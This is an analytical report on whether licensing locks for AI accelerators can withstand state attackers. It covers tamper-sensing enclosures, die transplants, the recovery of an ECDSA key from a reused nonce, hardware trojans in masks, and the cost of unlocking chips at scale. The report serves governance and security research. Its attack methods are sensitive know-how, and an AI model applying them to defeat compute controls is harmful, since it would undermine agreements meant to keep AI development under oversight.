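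But El-Hadedy designed the gate to stop faulty or hostile software, and left out physical attacks, including glitches and side channels. The gate also relies on someone trustworthy to control its reset and circuit configuration. A state that had the device in its laboratory could load a configuration without the gate.

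## Can a sealed enclosure disable the chip before it is opened?

El-Hadedy's gate would be much harder to bypass inside a housing that destroyed the accelerator when an attacker broke in. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose this kind of protection for AI chips. They want it to withstand even a determined state, because they hope rival governments will one day rely on it to keep agreements about AI.

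The proposal combines two devices. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and checks the chip's work against a set of rules. A secure enclosure, a housing that detects attempts to open it, surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. The rules could be elaborate, such as a limit on the size of training runs, but for licensing the guarantee processor only has to verify each license and stop the chip when there is none. It could also block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months or so. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues had already suggested in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) that each license could name the oldest firmware the device may run, so that an owner who skipped an update could not use the next license.

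Outsiders can audit a separate processor more easily than a whole accelerator, and manufacturers can use the same design with different chips. But the lock is then separate from the chip it controls, so anyone who gets the accelerator out of the enclosure intact has it without the lock.

### From a cut wire to a dead chip

The usual sensor is a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure's walls. A circuit keeps measuring the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), and a drill that cuts a conductor changes the reading. Another method measures how radio waves travel inside the housing, although Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype used only metal probes. Other sensors can detect laser light, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature.

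A small circuit then decides whether the readings indicate an attack. Petrie and colleagues keep it completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely, since a hacker might otherwise be able to destroy a country's AI chips. Several groups of sensors could each trigger the response independently, so that attackers have no single target. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner unplugs the device. In the 2024 design, the response also starts if the battery fails.

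When the device detects tampering, it first erases its secrets. It keeps its keys in memory that needs constant power, so it can erase them almost at once. Without its attestation key, it can no longer sign statements that the issuer will accept.

To destroy the accelerator as well, designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through it, next to essential parts such as the multiplication circuits. Capacitors would store enough energy to set the antifuses, which would permanently disable the circuits beside them. This method requires changes to the chip itself, but Petrie and Aarne also describe two that manufacturers could add later. Large capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, or an electrical pulse could ignite nanothermite, which burns at a very high temperature, on the chip's surface. Nanothermite would leave little doubt that the chip was destroyed,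 but it could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard.

Self-destruction has the same weakness as the remote off switch, which is that the chip keeps working unless something disables it. If an attacker disables the sensors or cuts the connection to the capacitors in time, the antifuses stay unset and the accelerator is undamaged. Making the response start when the power fails removes one way to defeat it, which is to disconnect the battery.

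### Why an erased key may not stop the chip

Erasing a key disables a device only if the device cannot work without it, and an accelerator needs no key to do its calculations. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider encrypting something it does need, such as its firmware. If the enclosure erased the key, the chip could not start. But all chips of the same model can use the same firmware, so a state would need only one unencrypted copy to start all of them, and one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could supply it. The key could instead protect settings the manufacturer has tuned for each chip. A stolen copy would then help with only one chip, although a state with good test equipment could probably work out usable settings for the others.

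A good test of any such design is to suppose that the attacker removes the compute die (the bare silicon that does the calculations) and mounts it on a new board with its own power supply and firmware, leaving behind the mesh, the battery and the guarantee processor. With an H100, the attacker would probably move the whole package, including the memory.

| What the design relies on | What the die does on a new board |
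|---|---|
| Erasing the attestation key | Works, but cannot prove its identity to the issuer |
| Erasing the key to shared firmware | Works once the attacker has one readable copy |
| Erasing the key to settings unique to each chip | Works once the attacker has retuned it |
| Setting antifuses in the die | Fails if they were set before removal, and otherwise works normally |
| A check in the die for its own guarantee processor | Fails until the attacker defeats the check |

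This kind of transplant is realistic. News reports from late 2023 described workshops in China that moved the processors of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards to new boards better suited to AI servers. Those cards had no sensors to avoid, but the reports suggest that a state could do the soldering.

The last design in the table would cryptographically pair the accelerator with one particular processor, an idea Petrie and colleagues mentioned briefly in 2024. For example, the die could send the processor a nonce and start only after receiving a correctly signed response. But the check is then a circuit on the die, which an attacker can glitch or edit once the die is on a workbench. The pairing would be stronger if many security blocks enforced it, because an attacker could concentrate on a single check. An enclosure can make these circuits harder to reach, but the chip still needs a lock in the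 silicon.

### What certified enclosures protect

Banks and governments have long used enclosures of this kind in hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys and use them on behalf of other computers. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such devices, has four security levels, and level 4 is the highest. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines.

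IBM's 4765 coprocessor, one of the better-documented modules, reached level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe its flexible envelope, which has four layers of conductive tracks under an opaque resin. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 0.3 millimeters apart. Their layout varies from device to device, so an attacker cannot simply reuse a map of one device's tracks on another.

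The same rating can cover different enclosures. HP's Atalla module had a much coarser mesh, with tracks a millimeter wide and a millimeter apart, yet it also came in a level 4 version. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find from the level 3 version was that it also erased its secrets outside a certain temperature range. They add that security certifiers score how much effort it takes to exploit a device and pass it if the effort is high enough. Certifiers do not count a hole in the enclosure as a successful attack.

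These ratings are encouraging for protecting keys, but a module can earn one without destroying its processor. To certify an enclosure for licensing, testers would also have to move the accelerator to another board and check whether it still worked.

Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current IBM and Private Machines devices. Cambridge researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model, the 4758, by exploiting its software, without opening the device. A guarantee processor that runs complicated, updatable rules would give attackers more software to search for such flaws than a simple license check would.

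In 2024, Petrie and colleagues, who made the proposal, wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably can, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### An enclosure that serves as the key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery, because the device derives its key from the cover. The cover is a flexible printed circuit with two sets of 16 conductors that cross at 256 places. Tiny manufacturing differences give each crossing a slightly different capacitance. When the device starts, a circuit inside compares the capacitances of the crossings in 128 pairs, calculates a key from the results and uses it to decrypt the device's data. Engineers call such a source of keys a physically unclonable function. Drilling through the cover changes the measurements, and therefore the key.

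The researchers measured 115 covers and drilled into several. A hole 0.3 millimeters wide changed at least 23 of the 128 measurements, and they expect this to destroy about 80 bits of the key. An attacker with 10,000 processors, each trying a billion keys per second, would need about 3,800 years to try every value of the missing bits.

They then drilled a hole five millimeters wide and reconnected the severed conductors with thin copper wire. This time 18 measurements changed, which destroyed about 62 bits. The same 10,000 processors could try all the possibilities in about five days. But a second check on the capacitances would have raised an alarm, and the researchers had made the attack easier by repairing the inner conductors before fitting the cover. They were aiming for protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 level 3, and assumed that attackers would leave the cover on and drill holes at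 least 0.3 millimeters wide.

This is good evidence that an enclosure can protect secrets while the power is off, but the design is less useful for disabling an accelerator. Without a battery, the device cannot detect an intrusion or set any antifuses while it is unplugged. A check at the next start would be too late if the attacker had already moved the die to another board. The device also needs continuous sensing while it is running, because deriving the key can take seconds and Petrie and Aarne want a response closer to milliseconds.

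Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, nevertheless argue for more work on battery-free designs. Batteries add weight and make devices harder to store and ship, and the little power they can spare limits how sensitive the measurements can be. Research on battery-free designs has continued, for example in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025).

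### Fitting an enclosure around a hot server

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to leave the enclosure. Heat would pass through solid metal fairly easily. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues calculated that a die giving off 700 watts through two centimeters of copper would be 42°C hotter than the copper's outer surface. If that surface stayed at 20°C, the die would be at 62°C.

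A sensor mesh in the path of the heat would be much worse. The plastic layers in the battery-free cover total only 129 micrometers, but if they conduct heat about as well as ordinary plastic (0.2 watts per meter per degree), moving the same 700 watts through them would take a temperature difference of roughly 550°C.

The mesh therefore has to surround the cooler as well as the chip, unless designers find a mesh that conducts heat far better. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. For air cooling, the wall could include metal foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Data cables need openings too, and an accelerator has more connections than a coprocessor, and they are more delicate.

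Repairs are a problem because an enclosure that technicians can open is easier to attack. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about 14 interruptions a year. Even if only one in ten required a repair inside the enclosure, technicians would have to open it more than once a year.

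With one chip per enclosure, technicians could replace the whole unit, but engineers would have to fit each enclosure closely to its chip. A larger enclosure is quicker to develop and could include spare chips to take over from broken ones, but an attacker who opens it gets all the chips at once.

The sensors also have to avoid false alarms in ordinary use. IBM specified an ambient temperature of only 10 to 35°C for its 4765. Immler and colleagues report that such modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration on the way can set off a false alarm. A false alarm in a security module erases keys, which the owner may be able to restore from a backup. In a licensed accelerator, it could destroy a $30,000 chip. If 1% of 100,000 enclosures had a false alarm each year, their owners would lose 1,000 chips, worth $30 million in total. At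 0.1%, they would lose $3 million. Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but this would also help attackers.

Power failures involve a similar trade-off. If a dead battery triggers the response, a state cannot leave its locked chips on a shelf for years while it looks for a flaw. But an honest owner could lose spare chips the same way. The 2024 design allows for a battery outside the enclosure, where the owner can replace it, but a state could keep replacing it too.

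### Practice units and prototypes

A state could sacrifice some chips to learn how to open the enclosures, just as it could to read their firmware. The key in a bank's security module may exist in only a few places, so a thief who triggers the tamper response may lose it for good. A state that wants computing power loses only one of many interchangeable chips with each failed attempt. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and destroys 1,000 to develop a method that then works 90% of the time. It would still have about 89,000 working chips. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to make each opening slow or unreliable even for a team that had practiced on hundreds of others.

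No published test comes close to showing that a sealed enclosure can disable a chip before it is opened. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from standard parts, at less than $5,000 per unit. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers, not as a device that met all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use in detail. Neither description includes test results for an enclosure around a data-center accelerator.

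The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for facilities that hold valuable AI models, calls for accelerators that protect those models even under physical attack. It does not provide a prototype, and it also requires guarded entrances and shielded rooms. The facilities' operators would want the protection to work, unlike a state with smuggled chips.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security". Those versions might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. If a sensor detected an intruder, the system could wipe its memory and perhaps its start-up code. A state could probably undo the wipe. If chips of the same model share start-up code, one saved copy could restore them all.

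Petrie and Aarne's proposed development plan, which would cost $10 million to $100 million, also starts with an enclosure that only records tampering. They estimate that this enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years and could be ready for use within one to three years. If a promising approach emerges, a separate project might develop an enclosure that could disable its chip before an openly hostile state got inside. They suggest that governments with access to classified research on hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure can be built.

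## What if the attacker goes after the keys, the cryptography or the factory?

Even if nobody can defeat a chip's enclosure or security blocks, the chip will run for anyone who presents a valid license. An attacker could instead steal the key that signs licenses, find a weakness in the signature algorithm, or get the factory to build a faulty lock. Any of these could unlock a huge number of chips at once, without the slow work on each chip that Petrie's hardware design tries to require.

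### Stolen keys

A thief who has the issuer's private key can sign licenses that chips cannot tell from real ones. Petrie notes that a thief with the manufacturer's firmware key can make altered firmware look genuine, including firmware without the license check. A dishonest employee could do the same without stealing anything. The firmware key is less useful against the hardware design, because the security blocks check licenses without firmware.

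A thief with the issuer's key could license 100,000 of the chips in Petrie's hardware design using one ordinary server. Issuing two licenses per block per day would take about 23,000 signatures per second in total.

The issuer might never notice the theft, because the thief only needs a copy of the key and the chips' owners no longer have to request licenses. Even if it did, it could not make the chips reject licenses signed with the stolen key. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could release an update with a new public key, but a hostile owner would not install it. In the hardware design, the public key is part of the circuit, so an update cannot replace it.

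Attackers have already stolen signing keys from Nvidia once. In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and published two certificates, along with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and within days security researchers found malware signed with them too. The group also demanded that Nvidia remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. In 2023, a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks.

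There is no public sign that Lapsus$ obtained the keys that sign Nvidia's GPU firmware, which the company may guard much more closely than the signing keys the group stole. But the theft is good evidence that a small criminal group can steal signing keys from a leading chipmaker, and that computers may trust a key for years after it expires.

A careless issuer could also reveal its private key through the licenses it signs. In ECDSA, the signature algorithm in Petrie's main design, the signer picks a secret random number *k* for each signature. The signature consists of a number *r*, which depends only on *k*, and *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*, where *z* is a number computed from the message and *d* is the private key. (The arithmetic is modulo a large prime.) If the signer uses the same *k* for two messages, anyone can subtract one equation from the other to get *k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂),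 and then *d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r*.

Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, and in 2010 hackers showed how to calculate its private keys. Even a slight bias in *k* can reveal the key to someone with enough signatures, and a license issuer might sign trillions. The usual remedy is to compute *k* from the private key and the message, so that signing needs no random numbers.

### Shared keys and lost keys

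Petrie recommends keeping the issuer's key in certified hardware security modules and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use it. Each party could add its own signature to the license, and the chip would check them all. Or each party could hold a share of one private key, and together they could compute a single signature without ever assembling the key. The chip would then check one ordinary signature and need no extra circuitry.

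Requiring more parties makes theft harder, but it also makes it easier to lose the ability to sign at all. Suppose that over the life of the chips, each party has a 5% chance of having its key or share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it:

| Who must sign | Chance that a thief can sign licenses | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| A single issuer | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.01% |
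| All three | 0.01% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three parties to sign, which Petrie gives as an example, is much safer in both respects than relying on a single issuer. But the figures assume that the parties fail independently. If they all bought the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every share. A party that refuses to sign has the same effect as one that has lost its key, so choosing the parties is partly a political decision.

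If too many keys are lost, every chip that depends on them stops once its remaining licenses run out. In the hardware design, the stop is permanent because nobody can change the public key in the circuit. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could sign a firmware update containing a new issuer key, and honest owners with stopped chips would be glad to install it.

An attacker might also destroy the keys. If one issuer licensed most of a country's AI chips, its vaults would be an obvious target in a war. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several regions, which is sensible, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

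Petrie also proposes using a different key for each batch of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. If the manufacturer divided 500,000 chips into 20 batches, one stolen key would unlock 25,000 chips. This helps only if the issuer stores the keys separately, since a thief who got into a shared vault could take all 20.

Separate keys are also hard to use with a public key fixed in the circuit. A factory prints chips from a set of masks, which work like stencils, so every chip from the same set gets the same key. A new key would need at least one new mask, and masks for the most advanced chips are expensive. The manufacturer could instead write the key into antifuses after production, but Petrie prefers fixed wiring because it leaves less room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration.

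### What if the algorithm weakens?

A signature algorithm is secure only as long as nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. Anyone who learned to do so could forge licenses without stealing a key.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. They did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses would affect the signatures proposed for chip licenses.

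The US government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

Cryptographers are trying to guess the rest from the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His main reason is that the NSA told operators to look for systems that use these curves but did not mention RSA, an older type of algorithm. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), Hurst is less confident because the agency's earlier guidance already specified larger curves. ECDSA uses elliptic curves,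 but Petrie does not say which one, so a designer could choose a larger curve even if Valsorda is right.

Whichever algorithms turn out to be weak, replacing them will be much easier in software than in hardware. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a common 256-bit curve, in March 2027. Google can do this in little more than three months because it can update the browser. Nobody can update the firmware of a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, so a user who wants a new algorithm has to buy a new device.

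Many computers contain a security chip called a TPM. Garrett (2026) writes in *What do we do with keys?* that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048 keys. He reasons that a weakened key in a TPM may still be safe enough if breaking the algorithm costs more than extracting the key from the chip, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. A license issuer's key needs a much larger safety margin, because breaking it once would let an attacker unlock every chip that accepts licenses signed with it.

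Honest users have a reason to replace a device with weak cryptography, but a state with locked chips would welcome the weakness. The issuer could refuse to renew a chip's license until the owner installed firmware with a stronger algorithm, but a state could decline the update and leave its chips switched off until an attack on the old algorithm became practical. It could then forge licenses that the old firmware would accept.

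### Using several algorithms

The safest time to choose a strong algorithm is therefore before the chip leaves the factory. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards after assessing results reported by Anthropic. Those results were probably the ones in Anthropic's separate papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main standards. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the newly disclosed weaknesses do not affect those standards either.

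The main post-quantum signature, ML-DSA, is a poor fit for Petrie's tiny security blocks. It calculates with polynomials that have 256 coefficients of 23 bits each. Storing one polynomial in ordinary on-chip memory, at six transistors per bit, takes about 35,000 transistors, and Petrie allows only 40,000 for the whole block. Its signatures are also larger, at least 2,420 bytes compared with 64 for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve. One round of licenses for 10,000 blocks would grow from 640 kilobytes to 24 megabytes. A manufacturer could still use ML-DSA in fewer, larger blocks.

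Hash-based signatures, which NIST has also approved, may suit small blocks better because checking one mostly means repeating the same simple calculation. But in the versions with the shortest signatures, the issuer has to track which of its thousands or millions of one-time keys it has used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge a license. An issuer might reuse a key if it restored an old backup after a disaster.

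Using different kinds of block, as Petrie proposes, would also limit the damage if one algorithm failed. Suppose half of a chip's 10,000 blocks use ECDSA, the other half use a post-quantum algorithm, and all of them guard essential logic. If somebody breaks ECDSA, an attacker still has to disable the other 5,000 blocks. An attacker who can safely disable any one block 99.9% of the time would succeed on about 67 out of 10,000 chips. Before the break, they would probably not have unlocked any of those 10,000.

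This protection depends on the chip requiring every license to be signed with all of its algorithms. If one valid signature were enough, an attacker would only have to break the weakest algorithm. Keeping a spare algorithm in reserve until the first one fails would not help much either, because a hostile owner could block the command to switch to it, just as they could block a remote shutdown command.

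The blocks without public-key cryptography store secrets that both the issuer and the manufacturer handle, so a thief has more places to steal them from.

### Sabotage at the factory

If an attacker altered the masks so that the lock could fail, every chip printed from them would have the same fault, and no update could repair the circuit. The alteration could be tiny. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tried this on the layout of a small processor. In one version they replaced two logic cells, the standard building blocks of a circuit, with cells that do the opposite, and in another they replaced three. The circuit that decides whether a program may perform restricted operations then always allowed them, which would let an attacker get around secure boot.

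Dorschel and colleagues did not have the altered chips made. They assumed that an attacker could intercept the design files on their way to the factory, or that a single employee with access could change them. The rest of the factory's staff would then unknowingly produce the altered chips.

An inspector can look for such changes by stripping a finished chip, photographing it with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the intended layout. Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four chips with features from 90 to 28 nanometers. According to Dorschel and colleagues, all the changes that Puschner's team missed were on the 28-nanometer chip.

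Sharper images of the same kind might not have helped. In the 28-nanometer set of cells, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs that had different functions but looked the same in the images. The 40-nanometer set had the fewest close lookalikes, so the problem does not grow steadily as features shrink. This makes it hard to predict how well inspection would work on an H100, which uses a much finer process.

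Designers can find the lookalike cells in advance and avoid them with little overhead. More expensive imaging may also be able to tell some of them apart. An even simpler test for licensing is to switch on a new chip without a license and see whether it works. To evade this test, a saboteur would have to leave the lock working until it received a secret signal. Dorschel and colleagues expect such a trigger to need many more altered cells, which would give inspectors more to find.

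Thousands of security blocks may be no harder to sabotage than one. If the designers finish the layout of one block and paste it 10,000 times, a change to the original appears in every copy. Petrie suggests making several different layouts of the same block, which would force a saboteur to alter each layout.

### How many chips must inspectors open?

Stripping a chip destroys it, so Petrie recommends inspecting a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered and inspectors always recognize an altered chip, they will find at least one in a sample of *n* chips with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Altered masks affect every chip, so *f* is 1 and a single chip is enough. If 1% of chips are altered, inspectors need to strip about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one, and at 0.1% they need to strip about 3,000.

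Sampling therefore works best against sabotage of a whole production run, which is also the kind that would help a state most. But if the change isn't visible in the images, opening more chips won't help. Comparing a chip with its layout also won't reveal changes made to the design before the layout was finished, because the two will match, so inspectors would have to check the design as well.

Rival governments may not believe each other's inspectors. A forum post, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, asks how an inspector can prove a finding when the inspection destroys the chip. If the masks were altered, a second inspector can open another chip from the same run and find the same change, but if only a few chips were altered, there may not be another altered chip to inspect.

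*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Oxford researchers, covers threats from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most harm, which would presumably include licensed AI chips. It also recommends that neutral organizations do the verification, using methods that let manufacturers share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

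### Which attacks favor a state?

A smuggler could benefit from a stolen key as much as a state could. The Lapsus$ case suggests that groups other than governments can steal keys, and they could sell forged licenses to anyone with locked chips. Shared signing would shift the advantage toward states, because their intelligence services are better able to recruit insiders or break into guarded sites in several countries.

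States also have an advantage in breaking the cryptography, because they employ specialists and can keep a discovery secret for years. AI could spread this ability, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that labs outside the United States also do research. Once somebody publishes an attack, smugglers can use it too.

Factory sabotage is the attack that most clearly favors a state over a smuggler. Someone has to make the change before the chips are produced, perhaps years before the attacker gets any, while a smuggler has to take whatever chips are on the market. But even a state willing to attack chips openly in its own laboratory would have to keep the sabotage secret until the chips were delivered, because the manufacturer could scrap the whole run if it found the change earlier.

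## When does unlocking chips cost more than it gains?

An attacker who can't steal the issuer's key or sabotage the factory has to unlock the chips it holds. Supporters of licensing argue that the locks don't need to be perfect, because a few unlocked chips are of little use. Petrie therefore prioritizes stopping attacks that are cheap to repeat on thousands of chips.

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

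Petrie and Aarne conclude that a lock is secure enough if breaking it costs more than it gains "for most actors in most circumstances". Their argument assumes that the attacker has to repeat its work on every chip, destroys some chips in the process, and could get computing power elsewhere, which limits what it would pay to unlock them. All three assumptions are plausible for a smuggler, but a state that holds the chips openly can weaken each of them.

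### The break-even calculation

An attack pays if

yield × value per chip × number of chips > fixed cost + cost per chip × number of chips.

The highest cost per chip that an attacker can afford is (yield × value per chip) − (fixed cost ÷ number of chips). The yield is the share of chips that still work after the attack. The fixed cost covers research, equipment and practice chips, and the cost per chip covers the work that the attacker has to repeat for each one.

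As an illustration, take a value of $30,000 per chip, the price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses for an H100. Assume a yield of 80% and a fixed cost of $100 million. (Nobody has published measured figures for either.) Each chip the attacker works on then gains it $24,000 on average:

| Locked chips | Fixed cost per chip | Most the attacker can spend on each chip |
|---|---|---|
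| 1,000 | $100,000 | The attack never pays |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $23,000 |

Even if the work on each chip were free, the attacker would need about 4,200 chips to recover the fixed cost. To end up with as many working chips as DeepSeek used, it would have to start with 2,560, and the fixed cost alone would be about $49,000 per working chip, more than the $30,000 it would pay for a chip that was already unlocked.

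The calculation leaves out what the attacker paid for the locked chips. This is reasonable for a state that already has them, because it has already spent the money. A smuggler deciding whether to buy would have to include it. If unlocking cost $5,000 per chip, a smuggler planning to unlock 10,000 chips could pay at most $9,000 for each locked one. So a lock that a smuggler can break may still make smuggling less profitable.

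### What a chip is worth to a state

Chips can be worth much more than $30,000 to a buyer who cannot get them legally. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that black-market prices for systems with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips had reached $1.1 million in China, about double the original cost. If the value in the example also doubles, to $60,000 per chip, the attacker still can't profit from unlocking 1,000 chips, but it can spend up to $38,000 on each of 10,000 chips or $47,000 on each of 100,000.

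The black-market price also limits what unlocking is worth. A state that can buy an unlocked chip for $60,000 has no reason to spend $70,000 on unlocking one. But this limit depends on a supply of unlocked chips. If every new chip had a lock, the only unlocked ones would be older chips and those the state could make itself. A state that urgently needed more might pay far above any past market price. In the example, unlocking 1,000 chips could be worthwhile once each was worth more than $125,000, and a government might accept that cost for a military project.

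A state may also want chips for work that takes less computation than training a leading model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a few compromised chips are enough to break some rules on deploying AI models or fine-tuning them (training an existing model further). Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. If training a model took 10,000 chips one month, 100 chips could fine-tune it in the same time.

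The scaling argument doesn't cover jobs that need only 100 chips. But a state could probably smuggle or rent that many unlocked chips for much less than $100 million, so it would have little need to break the locks.

### Does laboratory work scale?

Ansari thinks that even a state could not economically edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. That depends heavily on the cost per chip, for which Ansari gives no figure.

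Some university laboratories rent out focused ion beams for about $100 to $350 an hour. A forum commenter named jonathan h used these rates to estimate that changing a chip's circuits would probably cost less than $1,000, with about a day of preparation and under an hour on the machine for each change. He works for TamperSec, which develops secure enclosures for AI chips, so he has a commercial interest in showing that unprotected chips are easy to attack. His estimate also draws on research that only read data from a much simpler chip. The true cost for an H100 could be many times higher.

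At $350 per edit, the limit of $14,000 per chip for 10,000 chips would pay for 40 edits on each chip, and the limit for 100,000 chips would pay for 65. Even at ten times that price, a single edit would cost less than $14,000. If a few edits can disable the lock, the attack may well be worthwhile for a state. Editing 10,000 separate security blocks would cost $3.5 million per chip, so Ansari's conclusion is much stronger for Petrie's hardware design than for a chip with a single license check.

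Labor is also less of an obstacle than it seems. At one chip per specialist per day, unlocking 100,000 chips would take 400 years of work, which 400 specialists could finish in a year. If each specialist cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $40 million, or $400 for each of the 100,000 chips, and would yield 80,000 working chips worth $2.4 billion. Petrie and Aarne think a state that openly broke an agreement might assign thousands of technical experts to the problem.

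The ion beams would take longer to arrange. At one hour per chip, 20 machines could process 100,000 chips in a year if each ran for 5,000 hours. A state could afford the machines, which would cost $20 million or more in total, but it would also have to find enough people who can operate them reliably. If each chip needed 40 one-hour edits, the state would need 800 machines to finish in the same time.

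Unlocked chips also have to keep working for weeks in a large cluster. Meta's Llama 3 training was interrupted about once every 2.8 hours. If rough handling made interruptions ten times as frequent, a cluster of the same size would stop about every 17 minutes. The yield should therefore count only chips reliable enough for such a cluster. At a yield of 40%, the limit for 10,000 chips would fall from $14,000 to $2,000.

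### What the graphics-card workshops show

China already has an industry that reworks graphics cards for AI. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage chips from the broken circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand.

By October 2026, Chinese factories were apparently converting gaming cards for AI on an industrial scale. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarizes a report on a leaked video that reportedly shows workers removing the processors and memory from Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards and soldering them onto cards for AI servers. The report estimates that workshops convert thousands of cards a day. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) also describes mass conversion in Chinese factories, but its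 headline also mentions a secret recording, so it is probably not independent evidence.

Other reports also point to the trade. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) had reported the month before that large numbers of the cards were going into AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* describes a card with three times the usual memory, on sale for less than $4,000. This listing is weak evidence, since Gerke writes in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* that its price and specifications raise questions.

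If the estimate of thousands a day is roughly right, workshops converting 2,000 cards a day could process 100,000 in 50 days. This is good evidence that delicate manual work on each chip does not by itself prevent a large-scale attack. The high price of AI hardware was apparently enough to motivate the work without a national project to organize it.

But moving a processor to another board is much easier than editing its circuits. The solder joints under a processor are a fraction of a millimeter across, while the smallest wires inside are thousands of times finer. The workshops are therefore most relevant to locks outside the silicon, such as a separate guarantee processor that the chip can work without. They could probably also fit glitching equipment to thousands of boards once somebody had worked out how. But we can infer little from them about whether a state could make thousands of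 cuts inside each chip.

### Breaks held in reserve

A state can start looking for a way to unlock its chips while its licenses are still valid. If it buys chips legally, it can experiment on a few from the day they arrive, run the rest under license and keep any successful method secret. If it has found a method by the time the issuer cuts it off, its only remaining cost is unlocking each chip.

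Developing an unlocking method before a cut-off is like buying insurance, because it pays off only if the cut-off happens. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and can spend $100 million in advance to develop a method that unlocks them for $1,000 each. On the earlier figures, the method would gain the state $2.3 billion after a cut-off, so developing it would be worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off were more than about 4%. With only 10,000 chips, the chance would have to be above 43%.

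The state would also have a good reason not to use the method early. As long as licenses keep coming, it gains little from unlocking its chips, and the manufacturer could fix the weakness in the next generation if it found out. The issuer therefore can't tell from years of normal renewals whether the lock is secure or the state is saving its attack for later.

A firmware flaw suits this strategy particularly well because using it on another chip costs almost nothing and probably destroys very few chips. With a yield near 100% and no cost per chip, a $100 million search for a flaw would pay for itself after about 3,300 chips and return 30 times its cost with 100,000.

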